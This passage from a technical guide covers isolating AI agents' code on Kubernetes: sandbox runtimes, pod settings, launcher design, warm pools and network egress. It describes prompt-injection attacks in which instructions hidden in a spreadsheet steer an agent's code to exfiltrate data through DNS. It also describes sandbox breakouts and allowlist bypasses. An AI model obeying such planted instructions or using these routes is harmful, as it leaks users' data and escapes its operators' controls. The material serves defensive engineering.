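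Larger memory savings may be possible. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) modifies Firecracker and the guest kernel so that the agent's software can report when it is waiting and when a tool has finished. The host can then determine which memory to reclaim and when. On six tasks, with three coding agents, this reduced the memory in use by 34% to 45% and made the agents 1% to 5% slower. These results come from one recorded run per task and agent, and most firms could not easily maintain a modified kernel.

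For the example firm, one ordinary server would have enough memory for either containers or micro-VMs. If 60 customers use the platform at its busiest moment, containers at 200 MB each would need 12 GB. Micro-VMs would need 48 GB if each used four times as much memory as a container.

### Slowdown by type of work

Pure calculation runs at almost the same speed under all these barriers, because it needs few system calls. In the prime-number test, Docker, gVisor and Kata were within 0.4% of each other. Adding up a column of sales figures should therefore take about the same time in any of them.

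gVisor is slowest when a program makes many system calls, because each one has to go through the Sentry. When Moore and Zenla sent 10,000 requests to a web server, they recorded 15 ms for Docker and 220 ms for gVisor. Opening network connections also takes longer. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare agents, estimates that gVisor adds 2 to 5 ms to each new connection. Its agents mainly connect to a model that takes 500 to 3,000 ms to respond, so users wouldn't notice.

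Virtual machines handle system calls quickly because the guest kernel processes them inside the virtual machine. *ParaCell* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the simplest system calls took 96 nanoseconds in a Kata-style virtual machine and 404 in an ordinary container on an AMD server. About 300 nanoseconds of the container's time came from kernel defences against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing, so the result doesn't mean that virtual machines are always faster.

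Memory access is slower in a virtual machine because the processor has to translate each address twice, once for the guest and once for the host. Programs that jump around a large amount of memory ran up to 50% slower in the *ParaCell* tests. Compiling software, which mixes many kinds of operation, was also slow. When Moore and Zenla compiled the Linux kernel, Edera took 5% longer than Docker but was 59% faster than gVisor and 52% faster than Kata. A firm with a coding agent should test its own builds before choosing a barrier.

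Users notice less of this slowdown than the benchmarks suggest. Wu and colleagues' *ParaCell* paper uses an earlier estimate that tools account for about 40% of the time an agent takes to finish a task. If tools took 50% longer, the whole task would take about 20% longer.

Running a virtual machine inside another virtual machine can cause the largest slowdown. Most rented cloud servers are virtual machines, and some don't allow another to run inside them. Where they do, the outer system has to help with many of the inner one's operations. Earlier studies cited by Wu and colleagues found that this reduced throughput by a factor of up to 4.3 for programs that read and write a lot of data, and increased container start-up time by 114%. Renting a physical server avoids the problem, but Moore and Zenla found that Amazon's prices for one started at more than $4 an hour in 2025, or over $2,800 a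 month. In its default mode, gVisor doesn't need virtualisation features, so it runs on ordinary cloud servers.

### The case for restricting a process

Sandlock is an open-source sandbox that combines seccomp and Landlock. Wang and Zheng designed it for coding agents on a developer's own computer, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Waiting several hundred milliseconds for a container before each command would be annoying, and developers often don't have the administrator rights that some sandboxes need.

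In Sandlock's threat model, an attacker may control the sandboxed code or the data it reads, but the host kernel, the Sandlock supervisor and the agent's own software are trusted. The model excludes kernel flaws, side channels, attackers who already have high privileges on the machine, and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources.

Sandlock gives fixed rules to the kernel, such as which folders a script may read. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on what the script does. When a script tries to connect to a website, for example, seccomp pauses the call. The supervisor copies the address, checks it against a list of permitted destinations and makes the connection itself. If it let the script's own call continue instead, another part of the script could change the address after the check. If Sandlock can't make a decision safely, it refuses the operation. It also fails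 closed if the kernel lacks the Landlock features it needs, which arrived in Linux 6.12.

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a computer with a six-core AMD processor and 8 GB of memory. Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, handled about 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Under Docker, it ran at about 76% of its speed without a sandbox. Sandlock was slower when the supervisor had to check network messages, which raised the median time for a short exchange from 20 to 55 microseconds, a tiny delay compared with the time a call to a model takes.

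They also ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file or connect to a forbidden address, and Sandlock passed them all. The checks show that the rules work as intended, but none was a skilled attacker's attempt to break out. The performance tests did not include gVisor or Firecracker. Wang also works for Multikernel Technologies, which publishes Sandlock.

Sandlock's memory and processor limits are meant for buggy code. Wang and Zheng recommend cgroups against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine. For hostile workloads from many customers, they say that "a microVM remains the right answer".

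### The case for a separate kernel on shared machines

When customers share a host kernel, a single flaw in it can expose all of them. A dishonest customer on the example platform could wait for someone to publish a new kernel flaw, and the firm would have to patch every host before that customer exploited it. If each sandbox had its own kernel, the same flaw would usually give the customer control of only their own virtual machine.

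Customers who share a kernel can also slow each other down, even when there is no flaw to exploit. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a program that repeatedly requested memory for 80 minutes, and added a competing program every ten minutes until there were seven competitors. The program slowed down in ordinary containers and in gVisor, because in both, the programs kept competing for the same memory lock in the host kernel. Firecracker was slower at first, but the competing programs did not affect it after that, because it had already obtained its memory from the host. Holding on to memory therefore leaves less for the host, but also protects customers from each other.

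A separate kernel doesn't stop every leak. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* warns that sandboxes made from the same image may share files in the host's memory, and that small timing differences can then reveal information. DeepSeek shares such files between micro-VMs to save memory. This is sensible for a company that runs its own training jobs, but the example firm should share only files that every customer has anyway, such as Python's libraries, and never a customer's spreadsheet.

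Researchers have also reported escapes from virtual machines, including one described in SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*. A stronger barrier makes a script less likely to reach the host, but the firm still has to limit what the script would find there. DeepSeek, for example, separates the sandboxes' network from its trusted servers and allows communication only through one service.

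### The choice for 200 customers

The example firm should give each session its own virtual machine, because its customers have no reason to trust each other and the firm can spare the extra memory. Kata is the easier option because the firm already uses Kubernetes, which can select Kata through a setting. The scripts mostly do calculations, so they should run at nearly full speed.

The firm first has to check whether its cloud servers support virtual machines inside virtual machines, and how fast its scripts run there. If the servers don't support this or the scripts run too slowly, it can rent physical servers or use an outside sandbox service. According to the *Tide* paper by Wu and colleagues, E2B and Amazon's AgentCore both use micro-VMs.

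gVisor is a reasonable second choice if neither option is practical. Podala Narasimha describes gVisor and Kata as the two mature options for generated code on Kubernetes. Before choosing gVisor, the firm should test its charting libraries and PDF converter for unsupported system calls. An ordinary container, even with a strict seccomp filter, would leave all 200 customers dependent on one kernel.

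The firm could save memory by giving each customer organisation one virtual machine and running its employees' sessions in containers inside it. An escape from a container would expose only that organisation's files. This is acceptable if all of its employees may see the same spreadsheets, but a customer that doesn't let its sales staff see payroll data would object.

Whichever barrier it chooses, the firm should keep the orchestrator and its secrets off the machines that run sandboxes, and give those machines as few cloud permissions as possible. An attacker who escaped one sandbox could still attack the others on the same machine, so the firm should also delete each sandbox when its session ends.

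### The choice for one team

Now suppose the firm also builds an internal tool for its own team of 12 analysts. They are all allowed to see the same sales data, and most of the files come from the firm's own systems. The main dangers are a script that deletes the wrong folder and an occasional hostile file from outside. The analysts have little reason to attack each other's sandboxes.

Process restrictions suit this tool. The firm could set up one virtual machine for running scripts only, with no secrets on it, and use Sandlock to restrict each script inside it. The orchestrator would stay on another machine. Each script would start in a few milliseconds, and a script that exploited a kernel flaw would reach a machine that holds only files the whole team may already read. DeepSeek's platform has a similar structure, with many containers inside larger virtual machines.

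NVIDIA's guidance supports these priorities. It recommends a separate kernel but requires limits on network access, writing files outside the working folder and changing the agent's configuration. A team with little time should set up those limits before considering micro-VMs.

Sandlock works only on Linux, so the analysts would need something else if they wanted to run the tool on their own Macs. *SideKernel* (2026) compares five sandboxes for coding agents on macOS, including its own, in 23 tests of whether ordinary development tasks still work. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while the other three passed 12. These tests measure convenience, not how hard the sandboxes are to escape. The results suggest that the choice of product affects a developer's daily work as much as the choice of barrier does.

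The firm should reconsider its choice of barrier if the analysts start using the tool on attachments from strangers, or if another department with confidential data joins. The scripts would then no longer all belong to people who trust each other, and each group would need its own virtual machine.

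## Creating and configuring sandboxes on Kubernetes

The example firm has chosen Kata Containers, with a separate virtual machine for each customer session. This mainly affects how hard it is for a script to escape. The pod's settings determine what a script can do without escaping, and Kubernetes' defaults suit software that the operators trust. By default, a pod gets a service-account token, can change the programs in its own image and has no memory limit.

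### The settings, in order

The configuration below creates one sandbox. It adapts an example from Podala Narasimha to the current version of Agent Sandbox and adds an expiry time. Everything under the inner `spec` is a standard pod setting.

```yaml
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  name: analysis-001
  namespace: script-sandboxes               # 1
spec:
  shutdownTime: "2026-10-08T15:00:00Z"      # 9
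  shutdownPolicy: Delete
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: kata                # 2
      automountServiceAccountToken: false   # 3
      securityContext:
        runAsNonRoot: true                  # 4
        runAsUser: 1000
        seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}
      containers:
      - name: python
        image: registry.example/charts@sha256:<digest>
        securityContext:
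          readOnlyRootFilesystem: true      # 5
          allowPrivilegeEscalation: false   # 6
          capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
        resources:                          # 7
          limits: {cpu: "1", memory: 1Gi, ephemeral-storage: 1Gi}
        volumeMounts:
        - {name: scratch, mountPath: /workspace}
      volumes:                              # 8
      - name: scratch
        emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 512Mi}
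```

1. The sandbox goes in its own namespace, a named division of the cluster with its own permissions. A pod can load Kubernetes secrets only from its own namespace, so an engineer can't attach the orchestrator's secrets to a sandbox by mistake. The firm should give the service accounts in this namespace no permissions at all.
2. `runtimeClassName` selects the isolating runtime. Without this line, the script runs in an ordinary container on the node's kernel, even though Kubernetes calls the object a Sandbox.
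3. `automountServiceAccountToken: false` keeps the Kubernetes token out of the pod, so a script can't identify itself to the cluster's control interface. An engineer could still mount a token by hand, so a reviewer should read the list of volumes as well.
4. `runAsNonRoot` prevents the container from starting as root, the Linux administrator account. A script can't change files that belong to root, and if it breaks out of the container it reaches the virtual machine's system as an ordinary user.
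5. The read-only root filesystem stops a script from altering the programs in its image. Otherwise a hostile script could replace a Python library, and every later script in the session would load the altered copy. Scripts also can't install packages in the usual folders, so the firm has to build the charting libraries into the image.
6. Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, such as changing network settings or inspecting other processes. This sandbox drops all of them, and `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` stops a script from gaining more by starting a program that runs as a more powerful user.
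7. Limits on processor time, memory and temporary disk space stop one script from starving the others on its node. Under Kata they also affect the size of the virtual machine. Agent Sandbox's *Kata-Isolated Per-Owner Agent Warm Pool on AKS*, a guide for Microsoft's cloud, warns that a machine with too little memory will kill the programs inside it.
8. A script needs somewhere to save its chart. `emptyDir` provides an empty folder of limited size, which Kubernetes deletes along with the pod.
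9. `shutdownTime` ends the sandbox at a fixed time. If nobody sets it, Agent Sandbox keeps the sandbox until someone deletes it, and an orchestrator that has crashed may never do so. The default shutdown policy, `Retain`, removes the pod but keeps any persistent disks, so a customer's files could outlast the session. `Delete` removes the disks too.

The firm must also block a few settings that give a sandbox access to the host. A privileged container can use the host's devices and bypass almost every other restriction. A `hostPath` volume exposes a folder on the node. `hostNetwork` lets the script use the node's network connection and reach services that listen only on the node's localhost.

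### Rejecting a badly configured sandbox

A developer in a hurry may delete one of these lines to make a library work. Kubernetes can reject the resulting configuration with a Validating Admission Policy, a set of rules that the control interface applies to each request before it creates anything. Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* provides a policy that rejects sandboxes that lack an isolating runtime, a non-root user, dropped capabilities, or processor and memory limits. It also rejects service-account tokens, privileged containers and `hostPath` volumes. The rules cover every container in the pod, including those that run briefly before the main one starts, where a privileged container would be easy to overlook. The project's tests submit 17 faulty configurations to a real Kubernetes control interface, which rejects them all.

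The firm can't use this policy unchanged, because it requires gVisor and two settings specific to Google's clusters. It also doesn't require a read-only filesystem or an expiry time, so the firm should add both rules. The policy checks only Sandbox objects, so anyone allowed to create ordinary pods in the namespace can bypass it. Podala Narasimha therefore also applies Kubernetes' "restricted" security standard, which bars privileged containers, host namespaces and `hostPath` volumes from every pod there.

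On some clusters, even an ordinary pod that isn't on the host's network can reach the cloud metadata service, so the network rules have to block that service as well. According to Agent Sandbox's policy, keeping a sandbox off the host's network effectively blocks the service, but this doesn't hold on those clusters.

### Who may create a sandbox

Having the orchestrator request each sandbox from Kubernetes is risky, though it is the obvious design. The orchestrator constantly processes text from untrusted sources, and builders usually give it much broader permissions than the job requires.

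Some builders mount the Docker socket, a file through which programs send commands to Docker on that machine, in the orchestrator's container. A program that can use the socket can start a container with any of the host's folders inside, so it is effectively the host's administrator. Others run the orchestrator as a privileged container so that it can start its own containers, which gives it similar power. In both cases, a script that takes control of the orchestrator through some other flaw also controls the node and everything else on it.

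An account with permission to create any pod in a namespace can create one that loads any secret there or runs under any of the namespace's service accounts. An orchestrator with this permission in its own namespace can therefore get the privileges of every other program there.

Permission to create Sandbox objects can be just as broad. A Sandbox contains a complete pod specification, and Agent Sandbox's controller, the program that acts on these objects, creates the pod using its own permissions. A user who isn't allowed to create pods could therefore get one by creating a Sandbox. The project has addressed this risk with policies rather than by restricting what a Sandbox can specify. According to *github kubernetes-sigs/agent-sandbox v0.4.5*, that release added example policies to prevent privilege escalation through sandboxes.

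A safer arrangement puts a small launcher service between the orchestrator and Kubernetes. The launcher offers a short list of approved templates and has no function that accepts a pod specification. The example firm's launcher needs only three functions:

| Function | What the orchestrator supplies | What it can't choose |
|---|---|---|
| `start` | A template name, either `python-charts` or `pdf-convert`, and a session | The image, runtime, user, volumes or limits |
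| `run` | A script or a document for a sandbox that belongs to that session | Another session's sandbox |
| `stop` | A session | Anything outside the sandbox namespace |

The orchestrator then needs no Kubernetes permissions, and the launcher needs permission to request and delete sandboxes in one namespace. An attacker who took over the orchestrator could not start a container with the host's files in it, but would still get the orchestrator's secrets and could start many sandboxes, so the launcher should cap the number per customer. The launcher must never execute the text it passes along, and it should run outside the sandbox namespace.

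Podala Narasimha's design has a launcher of this kind, called a sandbox server. It is one of several tool servers behind a gateway that checks every tool call. The agent's pod has no network route to the cluster's control interface.

### The Agent Sandbox project

Builders could already put together a long-lived sandbox on Kubernetes by combining a StatefulSet (which gives a pod a lasting name), a service address and a disk for each agent, but Kubernetes (2026) calls managing this at scale "an operational nightmare". SIG Apps, the Kubernetes group that looks after applications, is developing Agent Sandbox to replace this improvised setup. Google Open Source Blog's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) describes the project as supporting both gVisor and Kata.

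The project adds four types of object to a cluster:

| Object | What it does | Who controls it at the example firm |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Describes one pod with a stable name, optional disks and an expiry time | Agent Sandbox's controller |
| SandboxTemplate | Stores approved settings for many sandboxes | The platform team |
| SandboxWarmPool | Keeps a number of sandboxes from one template running and unused | The platform team |
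| SandboxClaim | Takes one sandbox out of a pool | The launcher |

These types suit a launcher because a claim names a pool and doesn't contain a pod specification. Agent Sandbox's *Warm Pool Quickstart* makes the same division, in which administrators own templates and users submit claims. The caller can still use a claim to add disks and, if the template's policy permits, environment variables, so the firm should set that policy to `Disallowed`.

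Templates also have a safer default than Sandboxes created directly. If a template has no setting for the service-account token, the controller leaves the token out. A Sandbox created directly follows Kubernetes' usual default, so its pod gets a token.

When the firm tightens a template, sandboxes already in use keep the old settings. Unclaimed sandboxes may keep them too, depending on the pool's update strategy. After fixing a dangerous setting, the firm therefore has to end the active sessions and confirm that the pool has replaced the unclaimed sandboxes.

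Agent Sandbox is past its experimental stage but still changing. The installation instructions in its *Overview* use version 1.0.2, although the objects still have the version label `v1beta1`. Version 1.0.0 removed the earlier `v1alpha1` format, according to the project's *v1alpha1 to v1beta1 Migration Guide*. Podala Narasimha's published example uses that format, so a current installation will reject it until the builder changes the label. A cluster with objects in the old format has to upgrade to a 0.5 release first.

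Agent Sandbox creates pods but provides no isolation of its own, so isolation depends on the runtime the template selects. Red Hat, which released its own build in July 2026, says that without Kata the product "does not by itself provide a hardened security boundary". In Red Hat's demonstration, code from a prompt injection breaks out of a standard sandbox and reaches the cluster's secrets, while Kata confines the same code. Red Hat sells the Kata version and doesn't name the flaw that allowed the breakout, but any container that shares the host's kernel carries this kind of risk. An assessor reviewing a platform that uses Agent Sandbox should ask which runtime class it sets.

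### Support on Google, Microsoft and Amazon clusters

Most firms rent a managed Kubernetes service, and the three largest providers differ in how much of this work they take on.

| | Google (GKE) | Microsoft (AKS) | Amazon (EKS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating runtime | Managed gVisor | Managed Kata | None; the firm installs gVisor or Kata |
| Agent Sandbox controller | Managed add-on | The firm installs the open-source version | The firm installs the open-source version |
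| Main limitation | The managed runtime is gVisor, not Kata | Needs Azure Linux nodes and suitable machine types | The firm has to patch the runtime itself |

Google's service is the most complete. *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) announced its general release on May 20, 2026. It reports that a cluster can allocate 300 sandboxes a second, with 90% of allocations finished within 200 milliseconds. These are Google's own figures, and they describe handing over sandboxes that are already running.

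For Microsoft's Kubernetes service, Agent Sandbox's guide uses Pod Sandboxing, a feature based on Kata. The nodes must run Azure Linux on machine types that can run one virtual machine inside another. The guide still requires the operator to register a preview feature first, and it notes that Microsoft's documentation uses two names for the runtime class. A firm should check both points with Microsoft before it commits to this setup.

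The guide's setup is a demonstration and is not suitable for production. It runs the whole agent inside the sandbox and stores the model API key there in an environment variable, which any script in the sandbox could read. It also turns off authentication on the public address that leads to the sandboxes, and the guide warns that anyone who finds that address could send them requests.

Podala Narasimha reports that Amazon offered no managed sandbox runtime as of late 2026. A firm using Amazon would have to install gVisor or Kata on dedicated nodes and follow that runtime's security announcements. Kata may also require expensive physical servers there.

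The example firm could use Kata as planned on Microsoft's service. On Google's, it could reasonably accept the managed gVisor if the firm's charting libraries and PDF converter pass their tests. A small team on Amazon's service should consider an outside sandbox provider, because an isolation runtime protects poorly if nobody patches it.

### When a sandbox may be reused

Creating a new sandbox for every script separates scripts most cleanly, because nothing from one script can affect the next. But the platform has to reload the spreadsheet each time, and the model can't build on a table that an earlier script prepared. Agent Sandbox describes an example agent that creates a sandbox for each request, runs one Python file and then terminates the sandbox.

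| The sandbox lasts for | What a hostile script can affect later | Use at the example firm |
|---|---|---|
| One call | Nothing in later sandboxes | PDF conversion and email templates |
| One session | Later scripts and files in the same session | Data analysis and custom columns |
| One user, over many sessions | That user's work for days or weeks | None |
| Several users in turn | Other people's data | Never |

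Reusing a sandbox within a session carries some risk. If an employee uploads a supplier's file and then a confidential payroll file, a script that the supplier influenced could leave a program running to read the payroll file. The firm accepts this risk because most sessions involve one set of files, but it could offer a button that starts a fresh sandbox.

Keeping a sandbox for each user extends that risk over time. A hostile file opened on Monday could still affect that user's work on Thursday. Some products keep sandboxes anyway for convenience. Unique's *Agent Sandboxes*, a vendor's guide for operators, plans for one long-lived pod per active user. A long-lived pod makes more sense for a coding agent, whose user would otherwise wait for the same packages to install every morning, than for an agent that answers questions about spreadsheets.

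A sandbox reused across users can leak data in several ways. The first user's spreadsheets may remain in the scratch folder, or their data in the memory of a running process. A hostile first user can also leave behind a program that copies whatever the second user uploads. Deleting files between users addresses only the most obvious of these risks, so Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session.

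Labeling each request with the user's name doesn't solve the problem either. In the guide for Microsoft's service, a header on each request contains the name, and the agent keeps that user's chat history in memory. The guide says not to treat the header as a security boundary, because anyone who sends the same name to the same pod shares the history.

An auditor should check what happens to a sandbox after use. Agent Sandbox deletes a claimed sandbox along with its claim, and the pool starts a new one. ms-enclave, a Python library for sandboxes, offers a pool that lends a program a sandbox for one tool call, then reuses it for the next. Reuse could suit a single team's internal tool, but on the example platform it would pass one customer's used sandbox to another.

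### How many sandboxes to keep ready

Giving each session its own sandbox is practical only if customers don't have to wait for it. A warm pool avoids the wait, but the firm has to decide how many sandboxes to keep in the pool.

Suppose a much larger service than the example firm's receives 20 new sessions a second, and a replacement sandbox takes 2 seconds to start. Each session takes one sandbox from the pool, and the pool immediately begins to start another. During the first 2 seconds, 40 sessions arrive before the first replacement is ready. From then on, replacements arrive as fast as sessions take them. The pool therefore needs at least

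20 sessions per second × 2 seconds = 40 ready sandboxes.

This minimum is enough only if sessions arrive at even intervals. If they arrive independently at random, the number in any 2-second period still averages 40, but it varies. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for such arrivals, about half of all sessions would find a pool of 40 sandboxes empty and have to wait for a replacement. With 60 sandboxes, only about one session in 500 would wait, so a 50% margin is a sensible start.

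Demand also surges, such as at the start of the working day, so the calculation should use the highest rate the service expects. A surge to 40 sessions a second needs 80 sandboxes plus a margin. Automatic scaling helps with slow changes but not sudden ones. In the example log in Agent Sandbox's *SandboxWarmPool Scaling with HPA (GKE Specific)*, a pool took about 76 seconds to grow from 10 sandboxes to 100. At 20 sessions a second, 1,520 sessions would arrive in that time.

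The start time in the formula has to include everything that delays a replacement. Two seconds is close to Moore and Zenla's figure for Kata, but that figure leaves out the time to download the image and load Python's libraries. If the cluster is full and has to add a machine, a replacement could take a minute, during which 1,200 sessions would arrive. Google's service can keep suspended virtual machines in reserve for this case, and Royal and Hockin say this costs a fraction of keeping them running.

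The controller also limits how fast a pool can replace sandboxes. Agent Sandbox's *Performance Assessment* puts the maximum for one pool at about 70 to 85 a second. A single pool is enough for 20 claims a second, but the assessment recommends splitting the load across several pools above about 30.

If a claim adds an environment variable or a disk, Agent Sandbox starts a new sandbox instead of using one from the pool, because the sandboxes waiting there don't have the addition. The launcher should claim a plain sandbox and then send it the spreadsheet. This also keeps customer data out of the pool.

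The pool is only part of the capacity a service needs. If each of those 20 sessions a second lasted ten minutes, 12,000 sandboxes would be in use at once, and the 60 in the pool would add little to the bill.

For the example firm, with 60 people online at peak, the pool can be tiny. Even if all 60 logged in within the same minute, one session would arrive each second and the minimum would be two sandboxes. Five to ten would leave plenty of margin. Unique's guide sets the pool at half the number of concurrent users, which would be 30 sandboxes for this firm. At the guide's 4 GiB per pod, those 30 would hold 120 GiB of memory while idle. The rule is simple, but it leaves out how quickly users arrive and how long a sandbox takes to start.

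### Podala Narasimha's reference architecture

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 paper describes one of the few published designs that combine these pieces. The design puts agents, tool servers and sandboxes in separate namespaces, with a gateway between the agents and the tools. Sandboxes come from Agent Sandbox's warm pools, run under gVisor or Kata, and have no Kubernetes permissions and no access to outside networks. Most of the design is the same on all three cloud services, but the runtime class, the network rules, the link to cloud identities and the model's address differ.

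In the paper's example, an injection causes the agent to write a script that looks for a Kubernetes token and then attacks the kernel. The sandbox contains no token, and a monitoring program called Tetragon kills any process that tries to open the path where one would be. The kernel attack reaches gVisor's or Kata's separate kernel instead of the host's. The script also can't download more tools or send anything out. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that a flaw in the isolation runtime could still let the script escape.

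This argument is about how the parts should behave, and the paper contains no measurements. Podala Narasimha, an independent researcher, leaves attacking a working system and recording delays and costs to later work. The paper's table of threats and defences is also based on Narasimha's judgement.

The design is also for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters, so parts of it, such as human approval before a restart in production, don't apply to a platform that draws sales charts. The sandbox settings and the launcher carry over well because they don't depend on what the agent is for. The example firm can use them as a specification, but it will have to run its own attacks to find out whether its cluster meets the specification.

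## Limiting the network routes and credentials available to the sandbox

The example firm's scripts now run in Kata virtual machines that contain none of the orchestrator's four secrets. A hostile script can still steal a customer's sales figures without escaping, because it can read the spreadsheet the customer uploaded, and Kubernetes by default lets it send a copy to any address on the internet. Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes, said in announcing a $1 million contest for hackers that code in a micro-VM doesn't have to break out if the builders have overlooked a single network path.

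The harm a sandboxed script can do depends on where it can connect and which credentials it can use. Builders often set these limits separately, but each one reduces the harm from mistakes in the other. A stolen credential is less useful to an attacker if the script can't send it anywhere, and an open network route is less dangerous if the sandbox contains nothing valuable.

### Refusing outbound traffic by default

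Under default-deny egress, the network refuses every outgoing connection unless a rule permits it. Blocking only known bad addresses would have the same weakness as CrewAI's list of forbidden modules, since an attacker needs only one unlisted address.

On Kubernetes, a single network policy can cover every pod in the sandbox namespace:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
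metadata:
  name: launcher-only
  namespace: script-sandboxes
spec:
  podSelector: {}                  # every pod in the namespace
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: sandbox-control}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: launcher}
```

The policy applies to egress but contains no egress rules, so a sandbox can't open any connection. Its one ingress rule lets the launcher connect to a sandbox. The network allows replies on connections the launcher opens, so the script's output can return without an egress rule.

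The sandbox therefore never needs to contact the orchestrator. The same policy cuts it off from the database, the vault, the cluster's control interface and the other sandboxes. Passwords already protect some of these services, but a script that can connect to a service can still exploit a flaw in its login code.

An auditor should look for other policies in the namespace. Kubernetes permits a connection if any policy permits it, so a looser policy would allow connections that this one blocks. Kubernetes also leaves enforcement to the cluster's network plug-in, and some plug-ins ignore network policies without reporting an error.

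Network rules can also lapse. *Docker Sandboxes ICMP egress restriction bypass after daemon restart* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes one case. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in micro-VMs, blocked ICMP, the protocol behind `ping`, when it first created a sandbox's network. When Docker restarted, it rebuilt the network without the block, so a sandbox that had survived the restart could send data out over ICMP regardless of its allowlist. The example firm should therefore recheck its rules after restarts and upgrades.

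### Allowing some sites by name

The firm's data-analysis sandboxes need no outgoing connections, because the charting libraries are already in the image. A coding agent has to download packages and fetch source code. If the firm launched one, its sandbox would need an allowlist, a list of the only sites it can connect to.

Enforcing a list of allowed domain names is difficult because networks deliver data to numeric addresses. A post from Vercel describes the shortcomings of three obvious methods. Blocking DNS lookups for other names doesn't work because a script can connect directly to a numeric address. Filtering by numeric address is too coarse because one address can host many sites. An HTTP proxy, which forwards web requests, doesn't handle connections to databases such as Postgres, and programs have to be set up to use it.

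Vercel instead reads the server name that a program sends before encryption begins on each connection. This works for any protocol that uses TLS, the standard encryption for internet traffic. For older systems without TLS, Vercel uses rules based on IP addresses.

The script supplies the server name itself and could give an approved name while connecting somewhere else, so a filter also has to check that the connection goes to the named server. The filter's location also matters. According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, Vercel's firewall runs on the host, outside the micro-VM. A script that becomes administrator inside the micro-VM therefore can't simply switch it off.

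Even a filter that works perfectly can let data out if its allowlist is too broad. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる* summarises an August 2026 post in which Docker warns that default-deny with a long allowlist is closer to default-allow than it looks. A single entry can also admit more than the firm intended. If the list contains a wildcard for a hosting service where anyone can register a subdomain, an attacker can register one that the filter will allow. If it contains a whole storage service, an attacker can put their own account's key in the script and upload the customer's data to that account. Vercel lets builders approve a single bucket in Amazon's S3 storage service instead of all of S3.

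Many tasks need the network only at the beginning. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a sandbox that may contact GitHub and a package registry while it installs packages. The platform then blocks its web traffic without restarting the sandbox. Vercel supports the same sequence. But installing a package can run the package's own code, so untrusted code may already be running while the network is open. The platform should copy in the customer's files only after closing the network, and start a new sandbox if it needs to open the network again.

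Builders also have to check what network access a sandbox gets when they don't set a policy. Vercel's default policy allows unrestricted internet access, while its strictest mode blocks all network access, including DNS. Builders should also test an empty allowlist, because a program might interpret it as allowing everything.

### DNS and Amazon's AgentCore

The domain name system (DNS) translates names into numeric addresses. When a program looks up a name, a nearby DNS server passes the query to the server responsible for that domain, which the domain's owner can run. A script can therefore send stolen data to an attacker by putting it in a name under the attacker's domain and looking that name up, without ever connecting to the attacker's machine. The attacker can send instructions back in the answer.

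BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found this route in the AgentCore Code Interpreter, an AWS service that runs code for agents. AWS had advertised the interpreter's Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access", but code in it could look up any public domain. The researchers influenced the agent's Python code by hiding instructions in a spreadsheet. Once that code was running, they could send it commands and receive the results through DNS. They used this to read fake customer records and API keys that they had placed in S3.

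This closely resembles the attack on the example platform. The interpreter ran in a Firecracker micro-VM, which BeyondTrust praised as strong isolation, but the researchers did not need to break out of it.

The script could read those files because the interpreter had an IAM role, an AWS identity with its own permissions. AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore supplied a default role that could read every S3 bucket in the customer's account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* notes that the role also had full access to DynamoDB, a database service, and to every secret in AWS's Secrets Manager. An interpreter that draws charts needs none of these permissions. BeyondTrust adds that an interpreter can use a role meant for other parts of AgentCore, so a developer can easily give it permissions that only those parts need.

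BeyondTrust reported the problem on September 1, 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November but withdrew it about two weeks later, and in December it decided to change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026. Its report includes a public statement from AWS that its services were "operating as expected". AWS explained that Sandbox mode provides access to S3, which depends on DNS, and referred customers who wanted complete isolation to VPC mode, where they control the network themselves. The Hacker News reports that AWS also recommended a DNS firewall, which filters lookups.

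AWS then closed the route after all. BeyondTrust's updated report dates the change to April 15 and confirms that scripts can no longer send data out through DNS. Articles from March predate the fix, so their description of the service is out of date.

AWS's explanation accounts for DNS lookups of S3's addresses, but not of every other domain on the internet. The documentation needed correcting, because customers had relied on the word "isolation" when choosing permissions. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, reported the same DNS route to AWS in November 2025. It observes that people often give a sandboxed interpreter powerful roles that they would never give to one with internet access.

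Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Infosecurity Magazine that the case shows that perimeter controls aren't enough for agents that run code. He is right if he means that builders shouldn't rely on the network boundary alone. A role that could read only one harmless bucket would have left little to steal even while DNS was open. But the boundary was still worth repairing, because AWS's later fix removed this route for every customer at once.

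Docker Sandboxes had the same kind of flaw. OSV's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026) explains that the product applied its allowlist to web traffic, but its DNS server forwarded lookups for any name. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), the official record of the flaw, lists version 0.13.0 as the first affected and 0.33.0 as the first fixed.

On Kubernetes, an engineer can reopen this route by accident. A default-deny policy blocks name lookups, so the engineer may add a rule that lets sandboxes contact the cluster's own DNS server, which usually forwards queries for outside names. The example firm should leave DNS off, because its scripts have nothing to look up. For a coding agent, the firm could filter DNS with the same list of domains as other traffic, as Vercel describes in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*.

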